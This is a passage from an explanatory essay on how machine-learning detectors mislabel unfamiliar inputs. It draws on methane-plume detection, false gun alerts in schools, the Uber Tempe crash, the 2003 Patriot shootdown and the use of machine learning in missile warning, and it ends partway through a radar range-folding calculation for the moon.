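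As an invented example of this last step, suppose a certain amount of methane darkens three wavelengths by 4, 2 and 0 percent, and twice as much doubles each figure. A candidate that darkens them by 2, 1 and 0 percent exactly matches half as much methane. A dark roof that darkens all three by 3 percent doesn't match any amount. The closest fit is 3, 1.5 and 0 percent, with an average error of 1.5 percentage points. The system can therefore reject the roof even if it has the outline of a plume and the system has never encountered a roof before.

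Růžička and colleagues tested the system on 3,175 scenes. They ranked the candidates by the networks' confidence and, separately, by how well each one fitted the physical model, then counted the real leaks among the first 1,000 in each ranking. The physical ranking found 71 percent more than the confidence ranking, which put false detections near the top of the list. The networks were still necessary, because the physical check needs an outline of a possible plume.

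The team then put the system into daily use, set to send an alert only when the fit was very good. From January to March 2026 it processed 7,976 scenes and produced 46 alerts. Analysts judged 43 correct and one incorrect, and classed the other two separately as uncertain or possibly only part of a plume. A detector that falsely flagged 1 percent of those scenes would have produced about 80 false alarms. The team accepted that the strict threshold would miss many smaller leaks.

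A larger test gave somewhat weaker results. In the first validation set, every candidate below the chosen error limit was a real leak. When Růžička and colleagues applied the same limit to two years of older data, it produced 646 detections. Across earlier and new reviews, analysts confirmed 523 of them, including 157 that they had previously missed, and rejected 62, or about 10 percent. The other 61 were undecided or awaiting review. Some of the rejected detections may have been real, because analysts often reject a signal if they can't see a likely source on the ground.

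The benefit of the physical check also depended on the gas. Networks trained on methane plumes found hundreds of new sources of ammonia, nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide, because the first processing step makes plumes of different gases look similar. For ammonia, however, the networks' confidence ranked candidates better than the physical check did. All three gases have less distinctive absorption patterns than methane at the wavelengths EMIT measures, so a good fit is weaker evidence.

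A physical check tests whether an input behaves as the suspected object should, whereas the OOD scores described earlier measure how closely it resembles the training data. The impact calculation at Thule played a similar role in 1960. Such a check can expose an unforeseen false alarm without any examples of it. However, it will accept a harmless object that follows the same physics, such as a research rocket with a missile-like path, and it may reject a real missile that behaves in a way the check's designers did not model.

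### Simulated data and missile warning

The radar images, drone radio signals, infrared images of vehicles, and data on fires and gas plumes in these studies all came from real sensors. The data for the withheld aircraft in Zhao and colleagues' test were simulated, as were all the micro-Doppler signatures. Zhao and colleagues' network was also about 96 percent accurate on measured profiles of three aircraft, but all three were known classes. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan call some of their samples real, but these also appear to come from their simulator.

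Simulation lets researchers test rare conditions cheaply, and designers of missile-warning systems may have no alternative for some kinds of attack. But a simulator produces only the effects its programmers included.

None of these studies tested a detector for ballistic missiles, for missiles approaching an aircraft, or for nuclear explosions recorded by seismometers. Such tests may exist in published or classified work. Results on parked vehicles and small drones can't establish how a strategic missile-warning classifier would perform on unfamiliar inputs.

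A useful test would withhold whole groups of events from training, as in the earlier toy detector example, which left out every satellite. For a seismic detector, researchers could leave out every event from one region, because the rock between a source and a station changes the signal. For a missile-approach sensor, they could leave out one type of heat source, such as gas flares, and count how often the detector labels it a missile.

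## Case reports from detectors in use

The sensor studies measured errors on objects that researchers had deliberately withheld. In daily use, a detector encounters objects that nobody selected, and people or machines act on its labels. A few of the resulting errors did enough harm, or drew enough attention, that journalists or official investigators reconstructed what the sensor recorded, which label the program assigned and who checked it.

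### A snack bag in Baltimore County

Since 2023, the public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, have used Omnilert, a program that searches security-camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it sent an alert about a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School. The student told The Baltimore Banner that he had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice and had put the bag in his pocket. Police then arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found only the bag.

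By then, officials had rejected the alert. According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), Omnilert issued it at 7:04 p.m., and two school safety officials and a police liaison reviewed and canceled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

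Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had not noticed the cancellation, The Baltimore Banner reported. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge the image, and someone doing this on a phone could easily miss the second message, which cancelled the alert. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them from the county police, although only the safety staff were supposed to decide how to respond.

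Omnilert's monitoring team had looked at the image before the school officials did and reached the opposite conclusion. A company spokesman, Blake Mitchell, told The Baltimore Banner that the team verified the alert because the image "closely resembled a gun being held". He blamed the lighting, the coloring of the bag and the way the student held it, and added that most people would still see a gun. The student said the image police showed him looked like a bag of chips. The company declined to share the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

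The Inspector General gave a slightly different explanation, attributing the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held something that stuck out slightly past his fingers. If so, the bag's unfamiliarity may have mattered very little. The program would have responded to a feature common in pictures of armed people, much as AlexNet labeled a pattern "baseball" because it had red stitching. Engineers could test this by editing the bag out of the image and rerunning the program, but the published accounts don't describe such a test.

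The Inspector General also examined complaints that the program targeted students of color, and found no bias on the grounds that the program responds to moving objects and does not consider race or gender. The student's grandfather still believes that bias played a part. The finding doesn't fully resolve the complaints, because a program with no information about race could still make more errors with one group, for example if the contrast between a hand and an object depends on skin tone. Resolving them would require comparing false-alert rates between groups.

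Both the company and the school system said the technology had worked as intended. That claim is defensible if the program is meant to pass doubtful images to people, since the school's safety staff needed only two minutes to reject this one. But the accounts include no confidence score or other sign that the program's output was uncertain, and the first people to check the image confirmed its label.

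### A clarinet in Florida

In December 2025, a similar program called ZeroEyes flagged a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. According to Reason's short item *Brickbat* (2025), the program detected what appeared to be a man with a gun, and human reviewers confirmed the potential threat and alerted the police. The school went into lockdown. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1312* adds that officers reportedly searched classrooms and questioned a student. TechSpot quotes the principal's message to parents that there had been no threat to the campus.

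Human review failed to stop the false alarm in Florida and failed at its first stage in Maryland. A reviewer who looks at the same image as the program is only partly an independent check, because whatever makes a clarinet look like a gun in that image may mislead both. Police resolved each case by going to the school and finding the object, which gave them better information than the image.

It is also unclear whether either input was out-of-distribution (OOD). Engineers can train a gun detector on pictures of people holding harmless things so that it learns the difference. If Omnilert's training images included snack bags held at the hip, the Kenwood alert was an ordinary error on an ambiguous but familiar input. If they included nothing similar, the detector silently misclassified an unfamiliar one. The distinction would not have changed the police response, but it affects the remedy.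 An OOD score might catch the second kind of error, while fixing the first would take a sharper image or more training examples.

### The moon as a traffic light

In the case most like the 1960 alarm, a Tesla's driver-assistance system repeatedly displayed a low moon as a yellow traffic light. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* reproduces a post of 23 July 2021 by the driver, Jordan Nelson, whose video shows the error. Nelson wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down". According to Automology's *Tesla’s Autopilot Thought the Moon was a Yellow Traffic Light*, he later explained that it had not slowed drastically but that he could feel it hesitate. Levin reports in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* that other owners described similar errors with billboards and Burger King signs.

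The car's system mislabeled the moon as one of the objects on its existing list, though nobody had tried to cause the error. The same label kept appearing as the car drove on, so repeated readings did not correct it. Nelson, who could see the moon for himself, was the only check on the system, and the consequences were slight.

Comparing the object's apparent size over time might have exposed the mistake. A traffic light 100 meters ahead looks twice as large after the car has driven 50 meters, while the moon looks the same size. This would be a physical check, like the one that rejected false methane plumes. If Tesla's software made this comparison, it did not stop the label from returning.

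The only evidence is one driver's video and the press reports based on it, with no official investigation or published confidence score. The video shows the label but can't establish that the moon was unfamiliar to the system. Tesla's cameras must have recorded the moon many times before 2021, and some of those pictures may have been in the training data as unlabeled background. A low yellow moon also looks rather like an amber lamp, so this input too may have been ambiguous instead of new.

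### An "unknown" label in Tempe

Some detectors have a label for objects they can't identify. One was in an Uber Advanced Technologies Group test car that struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The main source is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's automated driving system combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It could label an object "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other", which meant unknown.

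The system then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its label. For instance, it normally predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever a label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions. Speed cannot be calculated from a single position, so each relabeling removed the evidence that the woman was moving.

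The table follows the labels from the first detection to the point at which the system recognized an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighboring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately stationary and along the neighboring lane |
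| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighboring lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane and path |

The system never labeled the woman a pedestrian. Treating her as stationary was a serious error, because a person walking at 1.4 meters a second covers about 7 meters, or roughly two traffic lanes, in five seconds. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label had changed back to "other" and the software planned to steer to the right of her. She was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the car could no longer pass her on that side.

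Even then the car did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because the company was concerned that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The system did not warn the human operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limit. It was not programmed to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was traveling at 39 miles an hour just before it hit her.

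The operator was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, but she was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB determined that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed.

The "other" label was reasonable for a shape the system could not identify, but the software that received the label treated the unknown object as stationary. The changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, and a more cautious design could have slowed the car in response, even without identifying the object.

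Uber had also turned off the car's factory-installed automatic braking, partly because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the results are probably near the best the system could have done. In a physical test, Thatcham Research, a British organization, sent the same model of car toward a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

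After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The company gradually removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in hard braking from false detections. It also ran a simulation in which a version from September 2018 recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Because that version didn't label her "other", the result doesn't show how much improving only the handling of that label would have helped.

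Unlike the moonrise, the woman's crossing was a known kind of hazard. Uber's fleet had traveled the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing between intersections and were trained for such hazards, but the engineers had not included this behavior in the software's predictions. The labels may also have changed because a person pushing a bicycle has some features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist.

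### A wrong label from written rules

Detectors that do not use machine learning can also give a familiar label to the wrong object. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defense battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry.

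The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The system's programmed criteria for such missiles included the object's flight profile and the lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight profile met them as the aircraft began its descent.

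The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, which probably explains the missing reply. The fault was most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, so it could not query the Tornado that way. The programmed criteria counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, although a friendly aircraft with broken equipment also fails to reply. In 1960, by contrast, the NORAD staff treated a missing impact prediction as a reason to doubt the alarm.

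The crew's radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward them, and they had about one minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to recognizing false alarms. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture that might have shown them the aircraft was friendly.

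The Board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In Tempe, however, a one-second wait used up time the car needed for braking. A delay gives a detector a chance to correct itself, but whether it is worth the risk depends on how much harm waiting could do if the first label was right.

Officials agreed that the Patriot crew had followed their rules but emphasized different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament there was no single cause. The British Board listed the failed equipment alongside the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the planning of aircraft routes. It concluded that the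 criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Investigators could make such a specific criticism because they could read the written criteria. The Kenwood investigators had no comparable rule to examine and had to explain the alert from the image. Written rules made this accident easier to investigate but did not prevent it. A broad written rule, like a broad region in a learned classifier, applies its label to anything that fits.

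### Why case reports give no error rate

The Kenwood, Oviedo and Tesla cases show that learned detectors in ordinary use sometimes give confident-looking labels to the wrong objects. The cases don't show how often this happens, because errors become news for reasons that have little to do with their frequency. If the Kenwood principal had seen the cancellation, the error would probably have remained unknown outside the school system. The AI Incident Database records another Omnilert false alarm in the county, on 7 November 2025, which also became visible through the police response, when officers searched Parkville High School and found no weapon.

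Missed threats are harder to find than false alarms, because if a detector overlooks a gun that nobody fires or discovers, there is no incident to report. Collections of cases therefore contain mostly false alarms, even for a detector that misses many real weapons. Successful detections may also go unreported. Julian Jones, a county councilman who had called for a review of the Kenwood incident, said in a statement reported by The Baltimore Banner that officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but he did not describe them.

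The Inspector General found that Omnilert had sent the school system thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1 percent required staff to notify the police. Suppose 7,000 cameras produced 5,000 alerts in two years. Each camera would have averaged one alert in about 1,000 days, but staff would have received about seven a day and needed to call the police about fewer than 50 over the two years.

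The 1 percent is not an accuracy rate, because an alert that justifies a call to the police may turn out to involve no gun, and one that doesn't may have correctly picked out a realistic toy. The figure also leaves out any guns that the program missed. Frequent harmless alerts could lead the people who review them to expect that the next one will be harmless.

The number of false alarms depends on how they are defined. Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in 2023. Its head of school security, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that the district had had no false positives, but he also described contacting the parents of students who were flagged while playing with toy weapons. He evidently does not count a toy gun as a false positive, though someone measuring how well the program finds real guns would. Errors in Charles County have not led to an incident like Kenwood's,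 which might be because alerts go only to the security team, or because the school system is smaller.

Better figures may come from a state evaluation of weapon detection in Maryland's 24 local school systems. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) schedules the final report for 1 December 2026. However, the law that ordered the evaluation keeps the information collected for it out of the public record, so outside researchers may be unable to check any error rates in the final report.

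## What documents show about machine learning in missile warning

Governments disclose far less about missile warning than Maryland does about its school gun detectors, so outsiders have to rely on redacted instructions, press releases, contractors' statements and academic papers. A notice that a squadron has accepted a system shows that the system is in service. A contractor's schedule is evidence of a plan, and a research paper shows only that somebody tried a method.

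### From a heat signal to an assessment

The most detailed public description of the American warning chain is an instruction that US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the successor to SAC, issued in September 2011. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted copy that the Nautilus Institute, a research organization, obtained in 2018. Hayes cautions that STRATCOM may have replaced the instruction and modernized much of the equipment, but he thinks the basic design remains the same.

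Missile warning starts with satellites that detect infrared radiation from a missile's engine. A control station at Buckley, in Colorado, processes their data and sends event reports to the warning centers. Large ground radars then search for the missile itself. In 2011 these radars were in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, England and at Thule, where the moon had set off the 1960 alarm. The commander of NORAD assesses whether North America is under attack.

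The instruction divides this work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means distinguishing a launch from known satellites and from noise such as auroras and solar glare. Discrimination separates threatening launches from others, and notification passes the result to command centers. A learned classifier could take over part of detection or discrimination. The instruction says the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated", only adjusted against the ability to detect. Engineers face the same trade-off when they set the threshold for an OOD score.

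The satellites support two kinds of warning with different tolerances for error. Theater warning covers missiles fired at forces or allies in one region. Because these missiles arrive quickly, commanders accept more false reports to get warnings sooner. Strategic warning informs the president and other national leaders, and the instruction allows "little room for error". Evidence of learned software in theater warning would therefore not prove that strategic warning uses it too, although both rely on the same satellites and the Buckley station.

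Officers also filter the reports. Hayes reproduces figures from a 1985 study showing that the number of conferences to evaluate possible threats rose fourfold between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. Only six of these conferences led to the more serious threat assessment conference.

### Why the chain needs two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology requires two sensors that rely on different physical effects to both report an attack before anyone treats it as confirmed. The United States mainly uses infrared satellites, which detect heat, and radars, which detect reflected radio waves. Something that deceives one often has no effect on the other. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts how a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight and clouds for five American missiles in September 1983. Sunlight produces no radar echo like that of a missile, so a radar would not have confirmed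 the report. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report because five missiles seemed too few for an attack and the system was new.

Requiring a second sensor to confirm an attack can make false alarms much rarer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the infrared chain falsely reports an attack in one hour out of 1,000, and the radar chain does the same, independently. Each produces about nine false alarms a year, but both do so in the same hour only about once in 114 years. However, more real attacks go unconfirmed. If each chain independently detects 95 percent of them, both detect only about 90 percent. Confirmation also takes time, since a radar can't detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon.

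The calculation fails if one cause affects both chains. A research rocket produces both heat and a radar echo, and a fault in the software that receives both reports could corrupt them together. Two learned classifiers might make the same mistake if engineers trained both on the same faulty simulation of an enemy missile. A second infrared satellite does not count as a different kind of sensor. The instruction requires such "stereo coverage" for full capability in theater warning because it helps to locate a missile in three dimensions, but sunlight could conceivably cause errors in both satellites.

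### American systems in service

No public official American document appears to confirm that strategic warning uses a learned classifier. The main system to examine is FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), which is modernizing the ground software for the warning satellites. Space Operations Command, then the part of the US Space Force that ran these systems, announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron had accepted a second delivery of FORGE on 23 September 2025. This put the new data processing into the squadron's daily operations at a center at Buckley that handles theater-level events. According to Sodders's Space Force article *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, FORGE is due to support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron and its round-the-clock national warning mission by early 2027.

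The 2025 announcement describes the software as faster, more accurate and "more automated", but automation can consist entirely of hand-written rules. Neither the announcement nor Sodders' article mentions machine learning. Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award* doesn't mention it either. It announces a $259 million contract, awarded to SciTec in April 2025, for the framework, the platform on which data-processing applications run. Because the framework is modular, the Space Force could add a learned application later without rebuilding the rest.

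Other descriptions are equally vague. The U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025) says a new long-range radar in Alaska has "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms", which could be hand-written rules or rules learned from data. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) calls the technology in existing warning systems "semi-automated", a term that could also cover either kind.

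### A planned filter for false tracks

The nearest thing to a confirmed use is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman developed for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a major part of the American warning constellation. The program compares dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. If the 6,500 include the false alarms, only about five a month are real. Hayes, citing an online video, gives a figure of six to 20 missiles for a single quiet shift at Buckley, so the two sources probably count different things.

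In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding any real events. In operation, that would still leave 240 false tracks for every real one. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, a page of product descriptions, lists a 70 percent reduction, which would leave 360.

Sodders doesn't report how many of the study's tracks were real or whether the developers had held them back from training, and the strength of the evidence depends on both. If real tracks were as rare in the study as in operation, there were only about 83 of them. A filter that discards 3.5 percent of real events would have about a one in 20 chance of keeping all 83. With 10,000 real tracks, discarding none would limit the likely error rate to about 0.03 percent. In either case, the limit applies only to missiles similar to those in the archive.

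Northrop's John Stengel acknowledged this dependence on known weapons in an interview with C4ISRNET, a military technology publication. When a country modifies a weapon or develops a new one, he said, the company has to add it to the training scenarios. Until then, the filter can classify the new missile only by its resemblance to older ones.

Stengel also said that the system would show a doubtful track to the operator with a note that it did not seem to be a real missile. Sodders, however, describes the aim as showing operators fewer false events. An operator could overrule a filter that only marked a new missile's track as doubtful, but if the filter hid the track, the missile would be dismissed without the operator knowing, like track G in the toy example. The 2011 instruction treats a missed missile in theater warning as a "mission failure", whereas a crew that releases a false report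 must immediately send a cancellation.

The filter is less likely to create a new false alarm, because it works on tracks that the existing software has already produced. If it lets an unfamiliar harmless object through, the operator receives an alarm that would have appeared even without the filter. But the operator might take that alarm more seriously because it has passed an extra check.

Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the Space Force planned to accept the program by March 2025 and that operational use would begin that year. The Space Force does not appear to have announced either step. SBIRS supports both kinds of warning, so an accepted filter might well affect the strategic chain. It would help determine which tracks get attention, but NORAD's commander would still assess any attack.

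*Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* describes a research prototype with a probabilistic classifier and a false-data filter for infrared satellite data, along with a tool for comparing a track with past ones. Its developers trained the system on synthetic data and tried it with six Space Force satellite operators. A trial of that size can show whether operators find such tools useful, but it can't establish how the classifier would handle unfamiliar real data.

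### Recent statements about AI in nuclear command

In War on the Rocks' 2026 *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continues on cybersecurity for nuclear communications. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, also from 2026, gives a more alarming account, using government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to argue that AI is entering systems that predict a nuclear launch. Predicting a launch relies on information gathered beforehand, so it is a different task from recognizing a missile in flight.

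ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with the former White House arms-control official Pranay Vaddi, lists early warning among the areas that AI "is starting to creep into". Vaddi was speaking in a personal capacity. Hayes has no doubt that AI applications already supplement American early warning, but he cites no evidence.

The best-known official commitment came before these comments, in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A machine-learning detector could supply the warning without violating that commitment, as long as a person still decided how to respond.

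### Chinese research and the fused verdict

The US Defense Department assesses that China has large warning radars and infrared satellites that would enable it to launch a counterstrike before an attack lands. China therefore has the equipment for dual phenomenology, the confirmation of an attack by two different kinds of sensor. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an April study for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, Richter and Tom (2026) argue that China probably does not require this confirmation.

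Part of Richter and Tom's evidence is technical research by people affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Two papers, from 2017 and 2018, used a neural network to combine a missile's characteristics, as measured by several sensors, into a single classification. The papers share authors and may be the work of one small group. People associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang later published a design for fusing sensor data, intended to make missile recognition faster and more automatic. Richter and Tom cite no evidence that any of these designs entered service.

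Sensor fusion can reduce the effect of noise in one sensor, keep a system working if another fails, and speed up detection. Richter and Tom object that it can hide which sensor detected what. Suppose a program measures the evidence from each of two sensors as the gap between that sensor's "missile" and "harmless" logits, then adds the two gaps. The table shows two invented events.

| Event | Infrared gap | Radar gap | Fused confidence in "missile" | Sensors that report a missile |
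|---|---|---|---|---|
| real missile | 4 | 4 | 99.97% | both |
| sunlight on a cloud | 12 | −3 | 99.99% | infrared only |

The sunlight gets the higher fused confidence, although the radar alone would give "missile" a probability of only 5 percent. An officer would notice the disagreement in separate reports, but would have no reason to doubt the fused result if shown only that. Richter and Tom think that operators short of time may rely on such a confident result. An infrared gap of 12 is quite possible, since a ReLU network's logit gaps can grow without limit far from its training data. Engineers could cap each sensor's gap at 4, which would lower the fused confidence for the sunlight to 73 percent, or display the separate results next to the fused one.

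Richter and Tom write that China's secrecy makes it hard to assess with high confidence whether it requires dual phenomenology, and that fusion does not by itself rule out such a requirement. They would consider a requirement more likely if they saw signs that operators use fused results only as advice, separate algorithms for each type of sensor, or more discussion of false alarms among China's leaders. They find few of these signs in Chinese publications, but this is weak evidence against a requirement because the subject is so secret. Research on recognizing ballistic missiles could also be meant for missile defense, where a false alarm might waste an interceptor but would not start a nuclear counterstrike.

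Richter and Tom also cite broader evidence about priorities, including a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, whose authors were more concerned with missed detections than with false alarms. A military research director was also praised for removing security measures that slowed command. But researchers affiliated with the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy have published studies on what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. In 2021, an expert writing in the PLA's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against automated retaliation, which Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to maintain.

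The United States is also combining data from its sensors. An officer quoted in Sodders' article on FORGE expects to correlate a satellite detection with ground radar information in the same system. This need not weaken dual phenomenology if each report's origin is recorded and somebody assesses each report separately. The article does not discuss whether FORGE will work this way.

### The case for learned warning

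Supporters expect learned systems to separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. In the master's thesis *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, US Navy officer Falcone (2019) argues that a network could remove many false tracks, so operators would examine the remaining tracks more carefully and miss fewer real missiles.

Falcone supports his first claim by analogy with radiology, where image-recognition networks have helped doctors miss fewer cancers. But missed cancers correspond to missed missiles, and he mainly predicts fewer false alarms. Radiologists also have many confirmed cases to learn from, while missile warning has no confirmed attack. He supports his second claim, about operators' attention, with what he calls anecdotal evidence. The later study of the SBIRS filter is better support because it used data from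 the warning system itself, although it concerned familiar kinds of track.

Richter and Tom report that several Chinese analysts share these hopes for better discrimination and more time. The source they name is a 2022 foreign-affairs journal article about military AI, not a test of a warning system.

Messmer also thinks that AI could give leaders more time because it analyzes data faster than people can, but she cites no study that measures the gain. The timetable in *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that faster analysis alone would save little time. It starts from a 1979 requirement that American land-based missiles be able to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. The launch sequence takes at least five minutes, which leaves at most 25 for detection, assessment, communication and the president's decision. In a fictional scene in the same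 article, an operator has less than two minutes to evaluate a warning. If that is realistic, a program that did the operator's work instantly would free less than two minutes for the other steps. Fewer false alarms would spare leaders some unnecessary crises, but wouldn't give them more time before a real missile arrived.

### The case against it

By 2023 Falcone was more skeptical. He and his co-authors argue that missile launches are too rare to provide enough training data, so engineers will need simulations. Those simulations depend on intelligence about enemy weapons, which may be wrong, and engineers may have few real events to check the simulations against. They add that a system trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

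Satellites record tests and space launches, and Hayes notes that the two sides in a regional war may fire hundreds of missiles in a day, so the claim that data is scarce is too broad. Northrop Grumman built its filter from an archive of such real tracks. A classifier can learn from these what a rocket in flight looks like, but it has no examples of a nuclear attack on the United States, so it can't learn how one would differ from the tracks in the archive.

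The North Korean missile is hypothetical, and Falcone and colleagues report no experiment on a warning system. The worry is still credible because Lee and Kim's basic radar detector accepted most of the withheld vehicles in several tests.

Messmer's argument about scarce data concerns nuclear crises, which are rare and depend heavily on their political context. It is a strong objection to software that interprets an adversary's intentions or advises a president, but it applies less directly to software that distinguishes a rocket plume from reflected sunlight. Falcone's thesis has a similar gap, because he expects engineers to train nuclear command systems on wargames, which record players' decisions rather than satellite measurements.

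Messmer also cites the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Patriot shootings of 2003 as warnings about false positives. She doesn't describe either system as using machine learning, so these cases don't show that a machine-learning system would be wrong more often. Falcone's thesis cites the evolved images of Nguyen and colleagues, but only to show how an opponent might deceive a network.

Falcone and colleagues' last objection concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of checking it. The thesis cites research by the psychologist Linda Skitka in which the bias mainly led people to omit actions they should have taken. If a filter hides tracks, operators might never look for a missile it had removed. The 2023 article adds that a warning system will nearly always be correct when it reports no attack. A program that always reported "no attack" would have made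 no errors since 1960. According to the article, users may therefore come to think a warning system more accurate than it is.

Falcone and colleagues propose reducing this risk by changing nuclear policy so that the president could order a delayed retaliation and cancel it if the warning proved false. The delay would allow time for more sensors to report, or for confirmation that a weapon had landed.

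## The moonrise worked through a learned detector

Nobody appears to have published a test of a learned missile-warning detector on radar echoes from the moon. This section instead calculates how such detectors would respond, using published figures for the Thule radar and invented training data. Because the training data are invented, the calculation can show why a given design would or would not flag the moon, but not how often real detectors would fail.

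### Where the radar would place the moon

A radar finds an object's distance by timing its echo. The moon is on average 384,400 km away, so its echo returns after 2.56 seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the pulses are identical, the receiver can't match an echo to the pulse that produced it, and it normally measures the delay from the latest pulse. A distant object then appears closer than it is, an effect engineers call range folding.

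The size of the error depends on the pulse rate. ARMSNET's *AN/FPS-50*, an entry in an online equipment database with no named author, gives 27 pulses a second for the type of search radar used at Thule. That is a weak source, but another figure supports it. According to Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960), the radar had a range of up to 3,000 nautical miles, or 5,556 km. At 27 pulses a second, the longest range that the radar can measure without folding is almost the same:

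299,792 / (2 × 27) = 5,551.71 km

where 299,792 km/s is the speed of light and the 2 accounts for the return trip. The moon's distance contains 69 of these intervals, with a remainder of

384,400 − 69 × 5,551.71 = 1,332 km

The moon therefore appears as an object 1,332 km away, well inside the area that the radar watches for missiles.

This figure illustrates the effect and is not a reconstruction of what the Thule computers recorded. The moon's distance varies by about 50,000 km, or nine folding intervals, over a month, so its apparent range can take any value up to 5,552 km, and engineers who had recorded one moonrise could not have recognized the next by its range. A pulse rate of 27.1 pulses per second instead of 27 would change the apparent range from 1,332 to 2,745 km. The moon's near side, which returns the first echo, is also about 1,700 km closer than its center.

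Speed is a better clue. The radar measured it from the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when an object approaches or recedes. The earth's rotation carries Thule toward the rising moon at about 0.1 kilometers a second, while a long-range missile travels at several.

### Two classes, range and speed

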